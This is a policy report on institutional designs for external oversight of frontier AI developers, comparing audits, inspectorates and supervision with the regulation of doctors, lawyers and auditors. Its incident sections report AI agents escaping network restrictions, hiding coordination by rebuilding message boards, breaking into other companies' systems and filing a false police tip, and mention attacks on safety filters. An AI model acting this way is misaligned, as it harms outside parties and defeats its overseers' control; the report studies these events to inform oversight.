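# Institutional designs for external oversight of frontier AI development

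## What external oversight of frontier AI means

External oversight of frontier AI means having a developer's decisions checked by people it does not employ and cannot direct. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. These companies decide when to train a new model, when to let their own staff use it and when to sell it, and for the most part they also decide whether it is safe enough for each step. People who agree that AI needs external oversight can want very different things, because the term covers both a contractor who runs a few tests before a launch and an on-site official with the power to halt the work.

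### Between the training run and the release

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) divides AI development into stages. A developer first gathers and cleans a very large amount of data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from that data, often using more computing power than at any other stage, and becomes a "base model" with general knowledge. Further training on curated examples and feedback then refines the model for the tasks people want done. The developer adds an interface and content filters, releases the system and monitors it in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work that follows pre-training, which includes letting a model use more computing power for each answer. An outsider who looked only at pre-training would therefore miss much of what makes the final system capable.

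Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, shows the sequence in practice. In its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks, Anthropic describes taking "snapshots" of the model at various points in training and testing a version without safeguards. Early signs suggested unusual ability, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. Staff began using it on 24 February. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic then released it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment but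 made the decisions itself.

An outsider could check a developer's work during training, around internal use, at release, and after something has gone wrong.

During training, overseers can test snapshots of the model and question the developer's choices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and argues for recording the earlier ones too, such as which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor.

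Internal use is easy to overlook because nothing has reached the public. Developers now have their best models write code, generate training data and do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use these roles to skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successors' training data. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used internally for a time before release. Yet most legal duties begin at external release, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains. Outside checks are feasible during internal use. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, who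 spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Developers commonly bring in outside testers at release but still do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, states that the company ran most evaluations in-house and that external evaluators' findings contributed to its decision to launch.

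The fourth point comes after an incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. This happened during training and testing, so a check that began at release would have come too late. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that a White House task force told AI developers in October to report incidents. A report only starts an outside check, and someone still has to investigate the incident.

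### Evaluation, audit, inspection and supervision

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter.

An evaluation is a test or measurement that ends in a finding. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, attacked non-public versions of the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. They found ways past the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. An evaluator usually cannot make a developer act on its findings.

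An audit compares a company's claims or conduct with a stated standard and ends in an opinion. For example, an accountant checks whether a firm's annual accounts follow accounting rules and signs a statement saying whether they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that third parties with deep access to non-public information do something similar for AI, verifying developers' safety claims and judging their practices against relevant standards. The paper adds that meaningful standards have to exist first. Without them, an "AI audit" is hard to tell apart from an evaluation with better access.

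An inspectorate is a public body with the legal right to enter premises, see records and require corrections. For example, a food-safety officer whom a restaurant owner did not choose and cannot send away may walk into the kitchen, open the fridges and order the owner to replace one of them.

Supervision is continuous oversight of one firm by officials with wide access to information and discretion over how to respond. The model is bank supervision. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes how bank supervisors review internal documents, interview employees at all levels, examine new products before they go to market and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They can begin with informal advice and become stricter only if the bank does not respond. Because they oversee the same firm for years, supervisors build up knowledge of it that an occasional inspector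 would not have.

Real arrangements mix these categories. For instance, an embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. It can see roughly what a supervisor can, but like other evaluators, it has no power over the developer.

### Six questions about any oversight body

Because the labels are slippery, it helps to describe a body by its answers to six questions.

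1. Who appoints it? A developer that picks its own checker can shop around for an easy one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.
2. Who pays it? An auditor who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy. The same paper calls for disclosure of financial relationships and for urgent work on other ways to pay.
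3. What may it see? Access can stop at the public product, or it can extend to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four "assurance levels". The lowest matches the best of current practice. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.
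4. What may it publish? Developers often hold a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from a public report. A redacted public version is more defensible if the full text goes to the company's board or a regulator.
5. What may it order? Responses can climb from a question through a warning and an order to a stop. At most AI companies an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything", in the words of Rosenbacke and colleagues.
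6. When does somebody review the body itself? Overseers can fall behind the technology or grow too friendly with the firms they watch. One remedy is an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, which Brundage and colleagues would model on the US board that oversees company auditors.

In June 2026, President Trump created a review window by executive order that may give national security agencies up to 30 days of early access to the models most capable in cyberattack and defence. Developers therefore neither appoint nor pay the reviewers, an independence that most evaluators lack. But participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Proposals for oversight also have gaps. Wills details what a supervisor could see and order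 but does not set a date for anyone to review the supervisor.

### Why speed matters

A developer may release a new model before a review of the last one is finished. Suppose a thorough review takes twelve weeks and the developer releases a model every eight. The first report appears four weeks after the model it covers has been replaced. If there is only one review team, the delay grows by another four weeks with each model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long models take to build and how long they take to check, so that anyone can see whether the gap is widening.

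New models can follow one another within months. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 just over six months after it first used Mythos Preview internally, and the card compares the new model with two others that came out in between, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Developers also keep adjusting a model and the software around it without changing the model's name. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Slow-changing matters such as governance would get a deep periodic review, a new release or a serious incident would trigger another, and automated monitoring would cover the rest. This may well be the right approach, but it would make auditing a permanent operation with ongoing costs.

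The obvious alternative is to check faster, but short checks miss things. When the June order came out, Fortune (2026) suggested that a window longer than 30 days might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Yet Anthropic reports in the Mythos Preview card that it found oversights late in its own evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, even though its staff had far better access than any outsider is likely to get in a month.

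Law changes even more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If he is even partly right, a statute that specifies the tests in detail will soon be out of date, which is one of Wills's main reasons for preferring supervisors with discretion.

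### The case for and the case against

One argument for outside checks is that developers assessing their own systems cannot foresee every risk and have a financial interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. More transparency would only partly help, because some details must stay confidential and only experts can interpret others. An auditor who works with several developers can also pass good safeguards between them.

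However, checks take money and staff time, and deeper checks take more of both. If participation is voluntary, careful developers bear this burden and lose ground to careless ones. An overseer with deep access also becomes a target for hackers, and published details of a company's safeguards could help rivals, attackers or even a misaligned model. Governments may lack the expertise to judge what they see, particularly when the firms pay so much better. Fixed compliance costs weigh most on small companies, so regulation can entrench the large ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of "regulatory capture", in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees.

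Some of these objections are stronger than others. A threshold that exempts smaller firms addresses much of the entrenchment problem, and Wills would start with the companies that build the most capable systems. Tighter security and tiers of access reduce the risk of leaks, though the public learns somewhat less. The shortage of expertise looks hardest to solve through institutional design, because anyone able to find what a developer's own staff have missed could probably get a job with the developer.

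### Where things stand in December 2026

Most outside checking of frontier developers still depends on the developers' consent, although California and the European Union now legally require some reporting. The six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws requiring embedded evaluators and setting speed limits on AI that builds better AI. This report reviews the evidence on which designs work, starting with the developers' own record and the history of older professions. It then covers theory, experiments, inspectorates, official inquiries, lay panels and expiring laws, and ends with governments'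 current powers, the first embedded evaluations and the current proposals.

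## How well frontier developers have policed themselves

With so few binding outside checks, the main safeguard for now is what developers do voluntarily. One source of evidence on how well this works is researchers' scoring of twelve companies' written promises, which doesn't cover the companies' conduct. The other is companies' own reports of incidents in which their models did things nobody had authorised. The detailed reports come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped decide what the public learned.

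### Scoring the written promises

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies each promised to publish one. By the end of 2025, twelve had done so, but six others that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in aviation, nuclear power and banking to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework omits the matter, 25% for a sketchy treatment, 50% for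 a decent one with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, two more checked the scores for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. These totals look worse than they are, because the researchers chose a standard that no AI company yet meets. The "peer ceiling" of 54% is more informative. It is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best result any company achieved on each criterion. Every part of that framework has already been put in writing by at least one company, so it is hard for the others to argue that such promises are impossible.

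The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to adopt practices that already exist. Banks have long had risk committees and audit departments that AI companies could copy, whereas good methods for measuring the risk of a frontier model may not exist yet.

### Who inside the company can object

Four of the governance criteria concern people who could challenge a safety decision. The table gives the scores of seven companies, in percent.

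| Company | Overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| G42 | 24 | 25 | 10 or less | 25 | 90 |
| Meta | 21 | 0 | 10 or less | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 10 or less | 50 | 10 |
| xAI | 16 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 | 10 |

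No company has the full set. OpenAI's framework lets a safety committee of its board review management's decisions, and the board may reverse them, but the framework does not mention internal audit. Anthropic's has a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve training and release decisions, though the scorers could not tell whether this officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Anthropic also sends its safety reports to a trust outside the board. G42, an Emirati company, promises yearly external audits and scored higher on governance than every other company except Anthropic. However, the researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped G42 write its framework. They also point out that a company behind the frontier may find it easy to make ambitious promises, since fewer people press it to keep them.

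None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so all scored 0% on this measure. For anyone designing external oversight, this is the most worrying score.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit team that checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and financial firms routinely have such teams. They do not count as external oversight, because the company employs or hires them. But an outside overseer with limited time would find it much easier to start from a good internal auditor's files than from nothing.

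Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (such as logging and access controls) and of governance. Developers have mostly paid for outside tests of particular models, which cost the most and go out of date the fastest, and for security certificates. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, even though governance audits are the cheapest kind and their results last the longest. Anthropic's framework did provide for a roughly annual compliance review by a third party, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that a risk report went to the right people, but would have no reason to check whether the report was correct.

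### Promises, practice and revisions

A high score does not mean that a company behaves well. Stelling and colleagues admit that scores depend on paperwork, so a careless company could score well and a careful one badly. They cite xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. Companies also earn points for having a process, whether or not it is any good. A developer could earn points for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that no model crosses it until it is too late.

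Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2025 xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores fell. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it explained the change at length. Anthropic's 34% score applies to the older policy. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups.

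It is hard to say, without applying the same 65 criteria to the newer documents, whether the industry as a whole would now score higher or lower. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give no scores in their review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, but they conclude that emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

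A developer can take a long time to understand what is happening on its own computers, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The company started a training run on 7 May. Within days, agents working on separate tasks were leaving messages for one another, and on 26 May they first gained indirect access to the internet, which they were not supposed to have. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI cancelled the compromised credentials and deleted the messages, but the agents built a new message board within days of the tests restarting.

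OpenAI learned almost by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because someone had used them in an attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI publicly confirmed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

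Fifty-six days passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the public confirmation, and for most of that time OpenAI did not understand what it was seeing. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have applied during the first several weeks. Someone with the job of asking about odd traffic and the standing to insist on an answer might have helped. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them in the weeks before the breach. Still, it is far from certain that an outsider would have been quicker, since OpenAI's engineers knew the systems better than any outsider could and even they missed what the May traffic meant.

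The most authoritative outside assessment is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, drew on the two companies' disclosures, an outside investigation by METR and wider research. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was overlooked. Its graver concern is that the way developers now train agents can lead them to pursue aims nobody gave them and hide what they do. In the brief, the panel also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A company cannot fix that by improving its own monitoring, so somebody has to collect reports from several companies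 and compare them.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and pushes ordinary corporate liability aside. This is partly a dispute about emphasis, since the panel did mention the neglected security. But they have the stronger argument about the delay, because people at OpenAI could see signs of the agents' misbehavior for weeks, whatever its cause.

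### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model did in a test) after OpenAI's disclosure. The scan found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and Anthropic reported them on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts. These included a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

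Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious. No team of people could read that much, so any outside overseer would also have to rely on AI for most of the reading, and would need some way to check a developer's model when it reviews transcripts from the developer's own models. The fourth incident is also a small piece of evidence for outside review, because preparing documents for METR revealed that Anthropic's internal search had missed some transcripts. This is only one case, and the company might have found them anyway.

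Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and rates these cases as much less severe than the earlier ones. It may well be right, but it also decided for itself what counts as severe.

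On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police tip line during a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The harm was slight because the department treated the tip as spam and did not pass it on to investigators. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the department as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable", though by these dates it was 81 days. An investigator would want to know how long Anthropic took to notice the tip and how long it then took to tell the police. Better monitoring would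 shorten the first period, and a reporting deadline would shorten the second.

### The companies' side

Both companies published unflattering accounts of themselves. OpenAI had less choice, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in, but it did much more than admit to it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains what happened and what OpenAI plans to change in security and monitoring. OpenAI also released a technical report and linked to METR's investigation. Anthropic found its first incidents by searching for them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits "a failure of operational security" and describes changes of practice. Kahn (2026) reported that it also paused some training for a time, and in October it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

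Some of the fault also lay with outsiders, and each additional evaluator adds a place where a dangerous test can go wrong. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's own testing.

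The companies' leaders have a broader defence, which is that no company can slow down alone. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right. They also said that a developer that stops while its rivals continue falls behind and may make nobody safer. If they are right, one company's good intentions are not enough, and the people running self-regulation have made a strong case against relying on it. The claim is also convenient for a company that would rather not slow down, and it explains only some of the record. Competition may leave security teams short of time, but OpenAI could have followed up the strange traffic in May without a rival's agreement.

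The number of incidents developers have disclosed is a poor basis for ranking them. The two companies with the highest scores for written promises also have the best-documented failures. This may be because the promises have little effect, or because companies that take safety seriously search harder and publish more. Anthropic's January incident stayed hidden until someone looked in the right place, and a developer that never looks will have nothing to disclose. No frontier developer is under a full inspectorate, so nobody knows whether outside officials would have shortened OpenAI's eight-week delay, or by how much. But two of the best-resourced developers, with complete access to their own logs, needed weeks or months to recognise what their models had done, and that is reason enough not to leave monitoring to them alone.

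## How medicine, law and accountancy lost control of their own regulation

Doctors, lawyers and auditors used to write the standards for their own work and decide who had met them, roughly as frontier AI developers do now. Between 2002 and 2009, British doctors, lawyers in England and Wales, and American auditors all lost much of that control, even though their professional bodies had stronger powers over members than any AI industry group has over developers.

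### British medicine

Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858, when 19 bodies regulated doctors using different tests of competence. The council kept a single register of qualified doctors, oversaw medical education and could strike off doctors for misconduct. The GMC's *Our history* calls the old council "the guardian of self-regulation", a model that let doctors decide what was best for patients. After a 1978 law, doctors elected most of the council's members.

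Two scandals discredited this arrangement around 2000. At Bristol Royal Infirmary, babies died after heart surgery at a much higher rate than at comparable hospitals, and the operations went on for years after a colleague raised concerns. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 250 patients over 20 years, according to the UK government's *Safeguarding Patients*. After a court convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed a drug habit, the GMC had sent him a warning and let him keep practising. Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman inquiry, concluded that the GMC had "focused too much on being fair to doctors", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Shipman report criticises UK medical watchdog*.

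In 2003 the General Medical Council shrank from 104 members to 35, and the share of lay members rose to 40%. The Privy Council, a formal body of senior politicians that advises the Crown, set out the new membership in its *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002* (2002), which still gave elected members 19 of the 35 seats. Smith recommended that elected doctors lose their overall majority, and in 2009 the elections ended. The Privy Council now appoints every member, half of them doctors and half lay. The *Constitution of the General Medical Council* (2009) defines "lay" strictly, excluding anyone who has ever been a registered doctor or holds the qualifications to become one.

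That half-and-half split was not based on data. Smith told MPs that she had little evidence about the right proportion, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Further written evidence to be reported to the House* (2008). She thought lay members were "too much the underdogs" but did not want to "frighten the horses" by cutting the number of doctors too sharply.

Doctors still pay for the General Medical Council (GMC) through fees, which it sets without Parliament's approval. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) explains that if the GMC neglects a duty, the Privy Council can give it directions and, if it disobeys, act in its place, but cannot alter the register. A separate Professional Standards Authority reviews the performance of the GMC and nine other health regulators. Ministers now propose to give that authority a legal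 right to documents from the GMC, enforceable in the High Court. On 3 December 2026, more than twenty years after the Shipman case, the government opened a second consultation, on who should oversee the GMC's decisions about individual doctors.

### Lawyers in England and Wales

Lawyers lost control of their own regulation without a scandal like the murders committed by the GP Harold Shipman. The Law Society regulated solicitors and also lobbied for them, and the Bar Council did the same for barristers. Clients complained about delay and cost, and about how the profession handled their complaints. The government asked David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the system.

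Clementi (2004), in *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales*, argued that one body could not put both the public and its members first. His clearest example was the Law Society's leaders restricting funds for handling complaints in the mid-1990s, which he found hard to see as anything other than members' interests winning. Only five of the 105 members of the Law Society's council were lay, and the Bar Council had about 120 members, none of them lay. Both bodies changed their chairman every year, which gave each chairman enough time to avoid trouble but not enough to see through a difficult reform.

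Clementi considered giving all regulation to a single new authority but chose a compromise. Professional bodies would keep day-to-day regulation but separate it from lobbying, and a new board would oversee them. He expected lawyers to take rules more seriously if practitioners helped to write them. The compromise would also keep regulation further from government and avoid losing experienced staff in a transfer. But he conceded that someone designing a system without long-established professional bodies might well prefer the single authority.

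The Legal Services Act 2007 largely followed his plan. It created the Legal Services Board, which has a lay chair and a lay majority. The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, appoints every member except the chief executive, and the front-line regulators fund the board through a compulsory levy.

The Legal Services Board has not worked well, although its design looks good. *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), led by Richard Lloyd for the UK government, found that the board "has lost its way in recent years". Lloyd says that it had too many priorities, that board members meddled in the staff's work, and that it oversaw the front-line regulators weakly while law firms collapsed and complaints rose. He also blames the structure, which he says is still something of a "regulatory maze", much as critics did before the Clementi review. About 46 staff oversee nine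 regulators, which oversee more than 197,000 lawyers. Independence from the profession left the board free to act but did not give it the focus or skills it needed.

### American auditors

An auditor's opinion is useful to investors only if the auditor is willing to displease the company that hired it. From the late 1970s, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants ran a voluntary system intended to ensure this. The profession had agreed the system with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, as an alternative to legislation. According to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), the profession set its own standards and monitored compliance with them. Audit firms reviewed one another's work, and a Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews.

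The Public Oversight Board was weaker than its name suggested. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher, had been a partner at the audit firm Arthur Andersen until 1981, and its vice-chairman was a former partner at Price Waterhouse (Public Oversight Board, 2002). It may be a little unfair to hold this against Bowsher, who had spent the fifteen years after that running the government's audit office. Funding was the bigger problem. In 2000 the board wanted to review whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, but the profession's institute refused to pay for the work.

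The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding huge losses. Its auditor, Andersen, had approved its accounts year after year. Weeks after the collapse, Deloitte, another large firm, completed its peer review of Andersen and passed it. Andersen fell apart after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, a conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2005. When the SEC proposed a replacement system in 2002, it cited doubts about peer review and discipline, and the "ineffectiveness" of the Public Oversight Board.

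The US Congress went further with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which became law on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's five members and approves its rules, standards and budget (Center for Audit Quality, *Regulation 101*, 2021). The statute requires members to serve full-time, bars them from taking payments from audit firms and reserves exactly two seats for people who are or have been certified accountants (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7211*). The board is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on listed companies. In 2003 it also took over writing audit standards, a task many had expected to stay with the profession.

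The PCAOB's 2007 speech *Independent Oversight of the Auditing Profession* describes American policy as moving from a hands-off approach to negotiated oversight of self-regulation, and then to independent oversight by statute. By that scheme, frontier AI in the United States has just reached the negotiated stage, since the voluntary White House accord of September resembles the deal the accountants struck in the 1970s. In auditing, statutory oversight did not end the search for effective regulation. Williams (2021), in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation*, counts the PCAOB among many bodies that have contributed to this continuing search, and researchers have had to run separate studies to measure what its inspections achieve.

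### Appointments changed more than money did

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMC before 2003 | Doctors elected most members | Doctors | 104 members, about a quarter lay |
| GMC now | Privy Council | Doctors | 6 doctors, 6 lay members |
| Law Society and Bar Council, 2004 | Mostly lawyers | Lawyers | About 225 members, 5 lay |
| Legal Services Board now | Lord Chancellor | Lawyers' regulators, by levy | Lay chair, lay majority |
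| Public Oversight Board, 2001 | Largely the board itself | Audit firms | Included former audit partners |
| PCAOB | SEC | Listed companies, by compulsory fee | 5 members, 2 of them accountants |

Doctors and lawyers still pay for their oversight, but they no longer choose who oversees them and can no longer withhold the money. The Law Society could once underfund its complaints office, and the accountants could refuse to fund a review they found inconvenient. A front-line legal regulator, by contrast, must pay the Legal Services Board's levy even if it dislikes the Board's questions. This suggests that industry funding for AI oversight is tolerable if the developer has no say over the amount or the recipient, whereas a developer that hires its own auditor has a say over both.

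These cases are a biased sample, because inquiries and new statutes follow failures. A history of only the professions that lost control will make self-regulation look hopeless. A fairer assessment would also include industries that set up self-policing after a disaster and kept it.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety practice. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. It used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, adjusted for each plant's size and industry.

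Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. They attribute this to the lack of real penalties, which let heavily polluting firms benefit from the group's reputation without cleaning up. Because firms chose whether to join, the comparison cannot prove that membership slowed their improvement, but the results offer little evidence that it reduced emissions.

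The nuclear industry did better at regulating itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend weeks at a plant watching people work, then grade it. Chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

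Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why operators put up with this. Another serious accident anywhere could have closed the whole industry, so every company had a stake in how the worst plant was run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, could also shut a reactor down. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the state had shown that it would act.

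INPO is a single organisation with no comparison group. American reactors became safer in the years after Three Mile Island, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can cleanly separate INPO's effect from that of the rules. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, so the public has to trust that its grades are honest.

Still, INPO differed greatly from Responsible Care. It sent people to inspect plants, whereas Responsible Care in its first decade relied mostly on firms' own reports. Nuclear operators also faced a regulator that could close them. Most were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so an engineer could show another company's staff the plant's weaknesses at little commercial cost.

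### How far AI resembles these cases

Frontier developers have a stronger version of the conflict of interest that Clementi found in the Law Society. The Law Society had a formal duty to regulate in the public interest, while a developer's safety team works for the company whose product it might delay. AI developers do share some of the nuclear operators' interest in one another's safety, since a catastrophe at one would probably lead to restrictions on all of them. But they compete hard, and the details an inspector from a rival would most want to see are often trade secrets. Peer review on the INPO model would therefore need reviewers from outside the competing firms, or strict limits on what information reviewers could take back to their own companies.

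The comparison with medicine and law is weakest for individual practitioners. AI researchers need no licence, and no professional body can strike them off a register. A doctor whose hospital demands something unsafe can answer that they would lose their registration for doing it. A researcher who refuses an unsafe instruction has no such protection and may lose their job, while one who behaves recklessly can move to a competitor. Licensing researchers might help a little, but companies make the most important decisions, such as whether to train or release a model.

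Auditing is the closer match to frontier AI, because a few large, competing firms dominate it and the PCAOB registers firms. Andersen's collapse reduced the "Big Five" audit firms to four, and removing another would leave large companies with very little choice of auditor. A body with the power to strike off one of a handful of frontier developers would face similar pressure not to use it, particularly if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depended on that developer's models. Smaller penalties that the body would use may deter developers more than a ban they don't expect it to impose.

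Government control can also create conflicts of interest. Smith wanted the tribunal that judges doctors to be independent of ministers as well as of the GMC, because the state is the biggest customer of healthcare. Governments buy AI too, and many want their own country's developers to beat foreign competitors. A minister who appoints the overseer may therefore have reasons unrelated to safety for going easy on a developer.

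Clementi left front-line powers with lawyers' professional bodies mainly because those bodies already existed and had real strengths. AI has no equivalent bodies to preserve, so by his reasoning a government designing oversight of frontier developers today has less cause to build it around an industry body. It could start with the single independent authority that he decided against.

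## What theory says about inspectors and the firms they inspect

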